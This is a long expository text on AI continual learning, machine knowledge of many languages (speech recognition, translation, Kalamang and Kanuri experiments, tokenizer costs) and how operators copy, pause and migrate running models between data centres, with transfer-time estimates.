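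The brain seems to keep new learning from erasing old knowledge by learning at two speeds. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes gradually. People still forget a great deal, but learning Spanish doesn't make them suddenly forget algebra.

### Does learning have to reach the weights?

In *Teaching AI to learn*, Transformer describes a disagreement in 2025 over how hard continual learning would be to achieve. Patel called the lack of it a huge problem that nobody would solve within a few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026.

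That solution had not arrived by 27 October 2026, when Google Research's *The sleep framework* described models as largely static once deployed. Google proposes giving models a sleep phase. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes a model training on its own outputs during this phase so that what was in its context becomes part of its weights. The researchers tested this on tasks such as learning to translate new languages one after another. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) describes a related method, in which a model goes over its recent context several more times before clearing the cache. Longer sleep improved the model's recall of the cleared text and its reasoning about it, but only on artificial tasks, and the model stored a temporary state rather than being lastingly changed.

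None of this would be needed if a long enough context could hold everything a worker needs. Patel sets out this argument, then rejects it, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become useful, so perhaps a model could keep six months of experience in its context. Someone who read without a break for eight hours on each of 130 working days would get through about 20 million tokens. At V4.1-Flash's 890 bytes per token, the cache would take 18 gigabytes, which fits on a single AI chip. Storage is therefore no longer the main obstacle for text, though video would need far more.

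It is much less certain that a model could use 20 million tokens well, since most of the models tested have trouble reasoning over far fewer. Amodei told Patel that performance may get worse when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones.

Patel also argues that a cache can't keep growing as a model learns from more users, and that people generalize well partly because they have to compress what they learn. This fits the finding by Morris and colleagues that models began to generalize once they no longer had room to memorize individual passages. Patel adds that labs use 30% to 50% of their computing power to run models for users, and that almost none of this experience improves the models.

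Keeping the weights fixed has benefits too. Gabe Goodhart of IBM points out that people trust a model partly because it behaves the same way from day to day, and that a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users. A company can test a fixed model once before release, but it would have to keep testing a model that changed every night.

Patel seems to be right about skills that take a lot of practice, and the other side seems to be right about facts and procedures that can be written down. Results from BrowseComp and EdgeBench suggest that notes work well for jobs lasting hours, but they are weak evidence about jobs lasting months, where notes pile up and somebody has to decide which are out of date. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that even within long sessions, software agents increasingly reread files they have already processed, repeat commands that failed,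 and write summaries they don't need.

### A person with a diary

A person can also keep a diary, file every document and use a search engine. The model's record is more complete, because a transcript contains every word, while someone who writes a diary in the evening relies on memory. The model can also reread its record much faster. At the speeds estimated earlier for Trinity Large, eight chips would read a million tokens in about 15 seconds, or somewhat longer because processing slows on such a long text. A model could reread months of notes before every task, whereas a person has to guess which pages to check. For work where the lessons can be written down, such as knowing a client's preferences or the history of a lawsuit, the model probably already has the better memory.

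A person has an advantage over the AI when a lesson is hard to write down. After years on the same ward, a nurse may notice that a patient looks wrong before the instruments show a problem. The nurse could write "grey skin, quieter than yesterday" in a diary, but a new colleague who read that couldn't spot the problem as reliably. A developer might be able to train a model to do this with thousands of recorded cases, but the model wouldn't learn it from working its own shifts.

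Today's models resemble someone with severe amnesia more than someone with a diary. In 1953, surgeons removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he kept most of his older knowledge and could hold a conversation, but forgot it within minutes. A diary he could read in 15 seconds would have helped him a great deal. Yet when the psychologist Brenda Milner had him practise tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, he got better over three days, even though he never remembered having done it before. A model with fixed weights can't improve in that way, so if nobody saves its notes, it starts the third day exactly as it started the first.

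## How many languages a machine can know

A machine that learns languages by reading should be good at those in which people have written a lot. How many languages it knows depends on what counts as knowing one. Yoruba, for example, has tens of millions of speakers, mainly in Nigeria. A program might identify a text as Yoruba without understanding it. A better program might transcribe spoken Yoruba or translate it, and a still better one might solve problems in Yoruba as well as in English. A member of a Yoruba community can also joke, haggle, and choose the right greeting for an elder. When developers say how many languages a program knows, they usually count those it can transcribe or translate, often to a low standard.

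### How many languages there are

Ethnologue, a standard language catalogue, lists 7,170 living languages in its 2026 edition. Governments, schools and the media use only about 490 of them, according to Al Jazeera's *Where are the most endangered languages in the world?* (2026). About 3,200 are endangered because their speakers have begun to pass a more dominant language on to their children.

*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that slightly less than half of humanity has one of the 20 most used languages as a mother tongue. About 88% of people use one of the top 200 as a first or second language.

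Far fewer languages have enough digital text to train a model well. Alastruey's team at Meta found text in more than 2,000 languages in Common Crawl's web pages. They discarded low-quality pages and kept at most 50,000 documents per language. The collection contained no more than about 20 million documents, so at most about 400 languages can have reached that limit.

### What people can learn

The US Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats, plans on 600 to 750 hours of classes to bring an English speaker to a professional working level in Spanish or French. It plans on 2,200 hours for Arabic, Mandarin, Japanese or Korean, and about 1,100 for many others, such as Russian. At 1,100 hours each, 50 languages would take 55,000 hours. With 25 hours of classes a week, that is 42 years without a holiday, not counting homework or practice to keep up the earlier languages. Related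 languages would go faster, since someone who speaks Spanish already knows much of Portuguese.

A few people have apparently done better. Emil Krebs, a German diplomat who died in 1930, reportedly mastered more than 60 languages. A 19th-century biographer credited Cardinal Giuseppe Mezzofanti with 72, but only 30 of these were languages that he spoke extremely well and had often been tested in. Testing can show that such claims are exaggerated. In 1997, native speakers on a Chilean television programme questioned a man whom the *Guinness Book of Records* had listed as speaking 58 languages, and he failed to understand several very simple questions.

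### Speech recognition in 1,600 languages

*Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a speech recognition system from Meta that can transcribe more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no earlier system covered. The developers first trained it on 4.3 million hours of speech without transcripts, from which it learned what human speech sounds like in general, and then on transcribed recordings.

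The researchers measured its accuracy by the character error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct transcript.

| Transcribed speech available | Languages | Average error rate | Languages with an error rate below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 3.1% | 236 |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | under 5% | 841 |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 18.0% | 195 |

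If errors were random, a five-letter word would be correct about 85% of the time in the top group but 37% in the bottom group. Real errors tend to cluster, which leaves more words intact. Ten hours of speech is about 90,000 words, which even a child in a quiet home hears in a month.

These averages may make the system look better at everyday speech than it is, because much of the data for smaller languages comes from readings of religious texts. One version of the system got 2.9% of characters wrong on a largely religious collection in over 1,100 languages. It got 20.3% wrong on recordings Meta commissioned in more than 300 languages, many of which had never had a speech dataset before. Differences in both the languages and the material probably contribute to this gap.

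Speakers of a language that the system doesn't cover can give it a few recordings with transcripts as examples. To test this, the researchers trained versions of the system without 32 of the languages. The best version without examples got 26.3% of characters wrong in those languages, and a version with ten examples got 14.4% wrong. In German, one of the 32, the system without examples wrote *was kommt als nächstes* ("what comes next") as "vas comt als nekstes", as a person might who had heard German but never seen it written. With a few examples, it wrote "was komt als nächstes", leaving out one letter. Half of the 32 languages had plenty of recordings to test on, so the result may be worse for a language that nobody has recorded well.

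### Translation in 1,600 languages

The matching translation system, Omnilingual MT, also covers about 1,600 languages. Its developers scored it partly with ChrF++, which compares short runs of characters and words in the machine's translation with those in a human one. A perfect match scores 100, but even a very good translation scores well below that, because there is usually more than one good way to translate a sentence. The table shows average scores for the version with 8 billion parameters, and gives the amounts of data as numbers of translated documents, most of which are single sentences.

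| Translated documents available | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 million | 65.1 | 60.7 |
| 1 million to 50 million | 53.5 | 45.8 |
| 40,000 to 1 million | 38.7 | 30.8 |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | 27.6 | 18.8 |
| Fewer than 1,000 | 21.6 | 12.6 |

The lowest scores are almost no evidence that a system knows a language. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 16 when it translated into Kalamang, a tiny language of New Guinea, without any help. The model had probably seen almost no Kalamang in training, so a system can get a score as low as 12.6 without knowing the language.

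The developers also had the system translate the Gospel of John into English from 1,560 languages, and used an automatic measure to predict how human judges would rate the translations out of 5. Translations from about 130 languages reached 3.5, which the developers call good. About 440 languages reached 2.5, which means that the translation usually conveys the core of a sentence. Meta's previous system, from 2022, also reached 3.5 for about 130 languages, but it reached 2.5 for only 221, about half as many as the newer system.

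Writing in a small language is harder for a model than reading it, as it is for most people. When models translated the Bible from English, Omnilingual MT did better than chance in about 1,200 languages and competing models in only 300 to 400, though better than chance is still far from useful. In a smaller test of translation from well-documented languages into poorly documented ones, human judges gave Omnilingual MT an average of 3 out of 5 and its strongest rival 1.6. Most of Omnilingual MT's translations from Spanish into Tzotzil, a Mayan language of Mexico, got the lowest possible mark.

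Human organisations have covered even more languages. Over many generations, missionaries and local translators have put at least part of the Bible into more than 2,000 languages, and Meta's system depends heavily on their work. Google Translate, the service most people would use, supported more than 240 languages after adding 110 in 2024.

Meta compared its system only with models whose weights are public, and the best commercial models may do better. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) describes a test of such models that translates a text through a series of languages and back again. Most leading models did well on sequences of East Asian, Near Eastern and Central European languages, but Google's Gemini was far ahead of the others across the full range of languages.

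### Solving problems in Yoruba

A model could translate Yoruba well and still answer physics questions less accurately in Yoruba than in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists its models' scores on a multiple-choice exam covering subjects such as law, medicine and physics, as a percentage of each model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.8% in Spanish, 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, reaches 98.1% in Spanish but only 87.0% in Yoruba.

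The gap has narrowed quickly. In an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, the best score for Yoruba was 80.3% and the worst was 52.7%. That edition used a different translation of the exam, so some of the improvement may come from the change in translation rather than from better models.

These scores show that a model can apply nearly everything it knows to a question in Yoruba, though it may be translating the question into English and reasoning in English. A multiple-choice exam also doesn't test whether the model can write a good sentence in Yoruba. Yoruba has the lowest score of the 15 languages in the table, but it has far more written material than most of the world's 7,000 other languages.

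In the round-trip test, reasoning before translating prevented some severe errors in unfamiliar languages, but it couldn't supply words that the model had never learned.

### How languages help and hinder each other

A model that has learned chemistry from English textbooks can answer chemistry questions in Swahili because it doesn't store its knowledge separately for each language. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and examined what happened inside the model. The same internal features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages. Features specific to each language then helped select the right word.

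This sharing lets a model apply skills learned in one language to another. Alastruey and colleagues trained a detector of abusive language on examples in only English and Spanish. The detector took each sentence as a list of numbers, produced by a program that gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings, whatever their language. In a test on 30 languages, it did slightly better than an older detector trained on examples from 28 more languages, though the new detector also had the advantage of a newer program to produce the numbers.

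Closely related languages share words and grammar as well as meanings. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to translate using dictionary entries and example sentences in its prompt. The training material included four written varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland, and seven other languages with little text. On a measure similar to ChrF++, the model's average score for translating two Romansh varieties not used in training into German rose from 32 to 55, close to the 60 it reached on the four training varieties.

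The same training halved the model's average score, from 18 to 9, on five languages from other families, such as Wolof and Guarani. The model had learned to handle its training languages but had lost some of its more general ability to use the dictionary and examples it was given.

Training a model of fixed size on more languages also often makes it worse at each one, because they share the same limited set of weights. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. The ATLAS project (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) measured the trade-off with training runs that covered more than 400 languages. It estimated that doubling the number of languages without losing quality requires a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much text in total. Each language then needs only 83% as much text as before, because what the model learns from one language helps it with others.

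Going from 50 languages to 1,600 takes five doublings. If the rule held that far, the model would have to be about 2.3 times as large (1.18⁵) and would need about 12.6 times as much text (1.66⁵). Developers have often increased model size by more than that. But each of the 1,600 languages would need about 39% as much text as each of the original 50 had, and most small languages have far less. The shortage of text is therefore a much bigger obstacle than model size.

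DatologyAI's *ÜberWeb* argues that the apparent competition between languages for a model's capacity is largely a result of bad data. The company, which helped prepare the training data for Trinity Large, trained models with 3 billion parameters on English paired with one other language at a time. When it improved only the English text, scores in the other language rose for 12 of the 13 languages, by 3.9% on average. When it also selected and cleaned the other language's text with methods tailored to that language, the gain was 16.9%. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the experiments suggest that a model can lose quality for reasons other than limited capacity. Better selection won't help much with a language that has only a few thousand sentences of text, because there is almost nothing to select from.

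### Paying more for the same text

A model can work well in a language and still be slow and expensive to use in it, because of how its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, was built. A common method starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text, and makes that pair a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full. If the sample is mostly English, common English words soon get tokens of their own, while Korean words stay split into several tokens.

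The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the Korean company Upstage, with a tokenizer built from a sample with extra Korean. The tokenizers of global models use 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens as Solar's for the same Korean text. On general Korean text, Solar's tokens average 5.40 bytes, while those of the best global model average 4.36. A Korean syllable usually takes three bytes, so Solar averages about 1.8 syllables per token, compared with 1.45 for the other model.

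At the worst ratio, a Korean document that is 100,000 tokens long for Solar is 190,000 tokens long for another model. If both models charge the same price per token and write tokens at the same speed, the other model costs 90% more and takes 90% longer to write the same answer. If their context windows are the same size, the other model's holds only 53% as much Korean. With ordinary attention, the other model makes about 3.6 times as many comparisons to read the document.

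A bad tokenizer can also reduce quality. Alastruey and colleagues found a few languages that the system translated badly despite having over a million translated documents, and they suspect that rare scripts were sometimes the cause. They had enlarged their own system's vocabulary to 256,000 tokens to cover more languages. A larger vocabulary doesn't have to make a model much bigger. In Solar Open 2, all 196,608 tokens together account for 1.6 billion of the model's 250 billion parameters.

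### A language with one book

Most of the world's languages have so little text that a model can hardly learn them in training. But more than half have a dictionary and a grammar (a book describing how the language works). A model could read these in its context window.

In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues tested whether models could learn to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, using material from a 500-page grammar, a word list and some translated sentences. The best model scored 45.8 out of 100 for translating into Kalamang, while a linguist who learned from the same material scored 57.0. Google soon reported a score of 59.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context window could hold the whole grammar. It seemed that a model could learn a new language from a grammar as well as a trained person.

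In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the tests used only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction. To find out which parts of the book were helping, they separated the translated examples from the grammar explanations and gave each part to a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
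|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples made up less than a fifth of the book but provided most of the benefit. When the researchers added notes on the meaning and grammatical role of each part of a word, the examples alone scored 33.7 for translation into Kalamang, almost as much as the whole book. A prompt made up of examples from the book scored 38.9 with only about 800 tokens, compared with about 100,000 for the whole book.

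Later studies mostly found the same. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found that grammar excerpts added little when a model translated Manchu. Shaw and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 44.7 on Kalamang with the grammar alone, 56.7 with translated sentences alone and 58.2 with both.

Shaw's team then tried the same approach on Kanuri, which has nearly 10 million speakers around Lake Chad but very little digital text. They wrote longer, more realistic test sentences, such as one about the protective gear needed to use a grass cutter. GPT-4.1 scored only 19.2 on these with a dictionary and about 2,000 translated sentences, and 17.7 with the whole grammar. A linguist who knew no Kanuri translated 102 of the sentences using the dictionary and the grammar, and scored 19.3. The earlier success with Kalamang therefore depended a lot on the test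 sentences being easy. The linguist's low score also suggests that the books don't contain enough to teach anyone to translate sentences like these.

Training can make models better at using such material. Šnajdr and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-4B to copy correct translations and another by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for translations close to the correct one. The second version's average score on the five unfamiliar languages rose from 18 to 27, which is still poor, and it did worse on Romansh than the first. But all these experiments used small or fairly old models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may get more out of a grammar.

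A linguist who wanted to learn Kalamang properly would live with its speakers. The grammar exists because Eline Visser did fieldwork among them, listening and asking questions. An AI could ask questions too, over a phone, if some speakers were willing to answer them for months.

### Sounding like a native speaker

Shaw's team also gave Kanuri speakers pairs of sentences, one by a native translator and one by GPT-4.1 or the linguist, and asked them to choose one without saying which was which. On a scale where 100 means the speakers chose both equally often, GPT-4.1's best score for fluency on the everyday sentences was 15, and the linguist's was 12.

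To judge meaning, the researchers had Kanuri speakers translate the sentences back into English, and an English speaker chose the version closer to the original. GPT-4.1 scored 29 and the linguist 27. One original sentence advised people to stay away from anyone shouting in a public place. GPT-4.1's Kanuri version came back as "Whoever constantly investigates where meetings are being held should always be informed." The native translators made mistakes too, and in one of their sentences a toad came back as a salamander.

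Part of the difficulty is that Kanuri has no single correct form. The translators named several dialects beyond the two main ones, and they sometimes disagreed about which wording was most natural. A system trained mostly on the Bible has a different problem, since its language may be understandable but too old-fashioned and formal to sound like a local speaker's.

Models can mishandle casual speech even in languages with plenty of text. In the round-trip test, models that reason before answering did worse on informal text, perhaps because they overcomplicated simple remarks. Anthropic suggests telling Claude to write idiomatically, as a native speaker would. This probably helps in Spanish, where Claude was trained on millions of casual conversations, but it can't help in a language whose slang nobody has written down.

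Belonging to a community also takes more than knowing its language. A new doctor in a Yoruba-speaking town might learn the language perfectly and still need years to find out which families don't speak to each other. An AI would have the same difficulty, and people might never tell it about these rifts.

### What more languages would add

Current models can translate well between more languages than Mezzofanti reliably spoke, and the best can answer exam questions in many languages almost as well as in English. But an AGI's languages would give it less of an advantage over a person with Google Translate than one might expect from the number it knows.

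The AI's main advantage would be in finding things. Someone with translation software has to choose what to translate, which is difficult if they can't read any of it. Suppose a health agency wants the earliest possible warning of an unusual fever in a region where 60 local radio stations each broadcast in a different language. If each station is on air for 16 hours a day, the agency has 960 hours of speech to check. An AI could transcribe it all and look for reports of illness, including those that describe the symptoms without naming a disease. An organisation could do this too, but it would need about 120 people with the right languages, each listening for eight hours a day.

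The AI would be least reliable in the languages that the fewest other translators know. With 18% of the characters wrong, a transcript might lose the local word for fever, and the agency might have nobody who could notice. A historian can also use an AI to search land records in 20 languages for a disputed boundary, but a mistranslated clause could misidentify the field's owner. The historian would still need someone who reads the language to check the clauses that matter.

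Knowing many languages also lets an AI deal with people directly, without an interpreter who might be unavailable, expensive or biased. The 200 most used languages would reach 88% of humanity, although many of those people would have to use a second language. A system that could speak all 7,170 languages would make a great difference to the other 12%, about a billion people, but their languages mostly have the least text and the fewest recordings.

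## Copying and moving a mind between computers

People can read, remember and learn languages, though less than a machine could, but they cannot move their thinking from one brain to another. An AI model can make a similar move between computers because it consists of numbers that any suitable computer can store and use. Engineers have built systems that move running models for routine reasons, such as freeing memory on a crowded machine.

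### Five things an operator can do

Suppose the AI bookkeeper that found a supplier's dollar invoices runs in a data centre in Frankfurt, and its operator also has computers in Sydney.

| Operation | What the operator does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Puts the same weights on the Sydney computer, with or without the working state | A second bookkeeper, which knows these accounts only if the working state came too |
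| Moving | Sends the working state, restarts the job in Sydney and stops it in Frankfurt | The same job continues elsewhere |
| Pausing | Saves the working state and stops the computation | The job waits |
| Restoring | Restarts from a saved state | The job continues from the moment of the save |
| Branching | Starts two runs from one saved state | Two bookkeepers with the same past, which then learn different things |

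To continue the job in Sydney, the operator needs four things there: the weights, the working state, supporting software and access to tools. The software includes the tokenizer and the program that carries out the model's commands. The bookkeeper's tools include the ledger, the email account and the bank's payment system. Access to them usually requires a network connection, passwords and permissions.

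If only the weights and software arrive, the Sydney bookkeeper is like a well-trained new employee who has never heard of the supplier. If everything but the tools arrives, it remembers the accounts but can't open them. If a different model in Sydney reads the first one's notes, it is much like one person handing over work to another.

Restoring a saved copy of the bookkeeper doesn't undo what it did after the save. Suppose the operator saves its state on Monday, the bookkeeper pays an invoice on Tuesday, and the computer fails on Wednesday. The restored bookkeeper has no memory of the payment and might pay again unless it checks the ledger. Two copies started from the same saved state might also both pay the same invoice. DeepSeek's engineers dealt with a version of this problem when they trained V4. According to Hugging Face, their system can resume an interrupted training task without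 repeating the tool calls the model has already made.

An operator can pause an AI for as long as they like. Genewein and colleagues suggest that suspending an AI for a long space journey would be much simpler than suspending a person. An AI bookkeeper paused for a year would forget nothing, but the tax rates it remembered might be out of date.

### Digital and mortal computation

Two computers can run exactly the same model even though every transistor differs slightly from its neighbours. Digital circuits treat each voltage as either a 0 or a 1, so small differences don't affect the result. Hinton points out in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that this takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing. He calls such a model immortal because it can outlast any computer it runs on.

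The alternative is what Hinton calls mortal computation, in which a system learns to use the quirks of one particular piece of hardware. Suppose an analog chip has to multiply a signal by 1.8, and one of its connections delivers only 90% of the strength it is set to. By trial and error, the chip learns a setting of 2.0, which gives 1.8. On another chip, the same connection might deliver 110%, so a setting of 2.0 would multiply the signal by 2.2. With billions of connections, each with its own unknown quirk, a copy of the settings might be of little use on another chip, and what the first chip learned is lost when it breaks.

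Brains have the same problem. What a synapse does depends on the cells around it, so a list of one person's synapse strengths would be useless in another person's head. People have to pass on knowledge through imitation or explanation, and Hinton describes education as slow and painful.

This argument applies only to exact copying. The pseudonymous writer the gears to ascension (2023), in *Hinton*, accepts that a copied brain would lose tiny details, but suggests that a rough copy could practise imitating the original until it behaved almost identically. Nobody has tried this. The difficult part would be measuring 100 trillion synapses in one brain and finding out what else needs measuring. Sending the data would be easier, since the 59 terabytes that Bartol's synapse measurements imply would take only about 80 minutes at 100 gigabits a second.

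An AGI could therefore move between computers because it runs on digital hardware, not because it is artificial. If developers built one from low-power analog chips to save energy, it might be as stuck in its hardware as a person is. A commenter on the same post doubted that many people would want such a machine unless it were several orders of magnitude cheaper, because they would lose the ability to copy it.

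### How long a transfer takes

The time to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it takes 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours, at 1 gigabit a second, which is a fast home connection. At 100 gigabits a second, which is realistic between data centres, it takes 80 seconds. Distance adds very little time, because light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second and so covers 20,000 km, halfway around the Earth, in about 0.1 seconds.

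DeepSeek's V4-Pro is a good test case because its weights are public. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives its file size as 805 gigabytes, or about half a byte for each of its 1.6 trillion parameters, because DeepSeek stores most of them as 4-bit numbers. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take nearly twice as long to send.

The working state is far smaller. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, calculate that V4's cache for a million tokens takes up 10.3 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and about half that at the lower precision they use in practice. The text itself is smaller still. *KV-LTM* (2026) estimates that 11 million tokens of plain text take up about 49 megabytes, or about 4.5 megabytes per million.

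| What the operator sends | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 100 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro's weights | 805 GB | 1 hour 47 minutes | 64 seconds |
| Cache for a million tokens | about 5 GB | 41 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Text of a million tokens | 4.5 MB | 0.04 seconds | under 0.001 seconds |

If the weights are already in Sydney, only the working state has to move. The bookkeeper could then get there in about half a second on the faster connection, even with a million tokens of accounts in its context.

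Sending only the text is fastest, but the Sydney computer then has to read all of it again to rebuild the cache. If we adjust the earlier estimate for Trinity Large to V4-Pro's size, eight chips would need about a minute to read a million tokens. At 1 gigabit a second, sending the cache therefore takes about as long as rereading the text. Sending the cache is quicker only if the connection is faster than that.

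Engineers have tried sending the text and sending the cache. *ServerlessLLM* (2024) describes a system that sends the text, which was typically tens or hundreds of kilobytes, while the cache could be several gigabytes. Rebuilding the cache for 1,000 tokens took about as long as writing 100 new ones. *Mell* (2025) describes a system that moves many requests at once, some as text and some as caches, to avoid overloading the chips or the network. Newer model designs make sending the cache more practical because their caches are much smaller. By vLLM's estimate, the cache for a million tokens would have needed about 90 gigabytes in the design of DeepSeek's previous model. Sending that much data takes 12 minutes at 1 gigabit a second.

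Over a very slow connection, only the text is practical to send. At 2 megabits a second, a plausible speed for a spacecraft near Mars, V4-Pro's weights would take 37 days, the cache almost six hours and the text 18 seconds. It would be better to load the weights of an AI meant to work on Mars before launch.

### Moving without stopping

Engineers learned to move running software long before large language models existed. In *Live Migration of Virtual Machines* (2005), Clark, Fraser and colleagues reported moving whole operating systems between computers while their programs kept running. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one, so its entire state is in the real computer's memory.

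The simplest method would be to stop the virtual machine, copy its memory and restart it elsewhere, but then users would have to wait for the whole transfer. Clark's team first reserved space on the destination computer and copied the memory while the machine kept working. The machine changed some of its memory during this first round, so a second round copied only the changed parts, a third copied what had changed during the second, and so on. Because some parts changed too often for this to be worthwhile, the system eventually paused the machine, copied what was left and started it at the destination.

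A server running the game Quake 3 was unavailable for only 60 milliseconds while being moved from one computer to another, and players didn't have to reconnect. A busier web server was down for 210 milliseconds. Both moves took place within a local network, and the computers used shared storage, so the disks didn't have to move. Svärd, Walsh and colleagues note in *The Noble Art of Live VM Migration* that live migration has since become a standard feature of virtual-machine software.

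Moving a machine means copying it and then deleting the original. At the end of the pause, both computers have a complete, suspended copy. If anything goes wrong, the original starts again. Once the destination confirms that it has received everything, the first computer can delete its copy.

*Llumnix* (2024) applies the same idea to language models. The job is easier because old cache entries don't change. The system copies them while the model keeps writing, then sends only the few new ones.

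This quickly shrinks the pause for V4-Pro. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second and has nearly a million in its context. Sending its 5-gigabyte cache at 1 gigabit a second takes 41 seconds, during which it writes about 2,000 more tokens. The cache entries for those tokens total about 11 megabytes and take less than a tenth of a second to send. In that time, the model writes four or five more tokens, whose entries take a fraction of a millisecond to send. Almost all of the remaining pause comes from the messages the two computers exchange to confirm the handover.

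In the Llumnix experiments, moving a request between two computers interrupted it for 20 to 30 milliseconds, less time than the model needed to write one token. The length of the interruption hardly depended on the length of the text. Rebuilding the cache from 8,000 tokens of text would have interrupted the larger of the two models tested for 3.5 seconds. The models had 7 and 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

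The copy has to be complete, because losing even a few entries from a model's cache can ruin its predictions. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes earlier work by Xiao and colleagues in which a model's predictions collapsed when only the first few tokens dropped out of its cache. Keeping four of those tokens prevented the collapse. Many models direct a large share of their attention to the first token, regardless of its content, apparently because each attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention. In such a model, losing the first four entries out of a million could do more damage than losing a whole chapter from the middle.

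Even a perfect copy may not continue as the original would have. Different chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round the result slightly differently, and most software that runs language models picks each token partly at random. If an AI bookkeeper copied from Frankfurt to Sydney writes "probably an error" where the original would have written "possibly fraud", the two could reach different conclusions by the end of the day.

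### Reading in one city and writing in another

An answer can also start in one data centre and finish in another. Reading a long document takes a lot of arithmetic, while writing depends more on how fast the chips can fetch data from memory, so different chips suit each job. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, describes a system that reads long documents on one cluster of chips and sends the resulting cache over ordinary Ethernet to another cluster, which writes the answer.

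Some models produce too much cache as they read to send it between data centres. MiniMax-M2.5 uses full attention in every layer, and one server running it on a document of 32,000 tokens produces cache at about 60 gigabits a second. A reading cluster of 512 chips would need a connection of 3.8 terabits a second to keep up. Ring-2.5-1T uses full attention in only one layer out of eight, and a cluster of the same size running it would need about 170 gigabits a second, which a dedicated line between data centres can carry.

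In a test with a trillion-parameter model, the split system handled 54% more requests than a conventional one. Much of this gain came from better chips, and at equal cost the gain was about 15%. The system sends only long documents to other computers, because short ones don't benefit enough to justify the transfer.

### New weights in seconds

Weights are much bigger than caches, but companies have a strong reason to move them quickly. In reinforcement learning, one set of chips often runs the model while another adjusts its weights. After each adjustment, the new weights have to reach the chips that run the model, and expensive hardware may sit idle until they arrive.

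Kimi K2 is a model with a trillion parameters and about a terabyte of weights. LMSYS, which develops open software for running models, reports in *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) that updating it took several minutes through disks and 53 seconds with a standard method in which a few chips broadcast all the weights. LMSYS cut the time to 7.2 seconds by having every training chip send its share directly to the chips that needed it. A more complicated system, described in *fabric-lib* (2025), transferred a model of the same size from 256 training chips to 128 others in 1.3 seconds.

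Copying is faster still within a single rack of servers. Zhu's team copied V4-Pro's weights from one server already running it to eight others in about 0.32 seconds. Standard software took at least 45 seconds to load the weights onto a single server, even from that server's own main memory. It handled them as tens of thousands of separate pieces, and the hardware moved data less than 3% of the time. Zhu's team packed the pieces into one continuous block and arranged the servers in a chain, with each passing data to the next while still receiving it. If all eight had copied from the first server, they would have shared its connection, and each copy would have arrived at about an eighth of the speed.

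These times depend on unusually fast networks. Each server in the chain received data at about 22 terabits a second, more than 200 times as fast as the 100-gigabit connection to Sydney.

For longer distances, engineers can send only the weights that have changed. According to *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), the software company Cursor put a series of these changes in ordinary cloud storage, and clusters in different parts of the world used them to rebuild the latest version of its model. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a test over the public internet in which this approach cut the data sent by a factor of over 100 without affecting the training. If the same saving applied to V4-Pro, an update would take about a minute at 1 gigabit a second. The destination must already have the previous version, so this method can't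 be used to move a model to a new place.

### What the destination needs

A model sent over a fast connection still needs a computer at the other end that can run it. vLLM's example of a single-server setup for V4-Pro uses eight of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold 4% of the weights. A server with eight such chips draws around 14 kilowatts, about as much as a dozen American homes use on average, though it can serve many users at once.

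The destination also needs to have chips available, so an AI may be able to cross the world in half a second but then have to wait hours for a computer. Before each stage of a move, the Llumnix software tries to reserve enough memory at the destination, and if there isn't enough, the request stays where it is.

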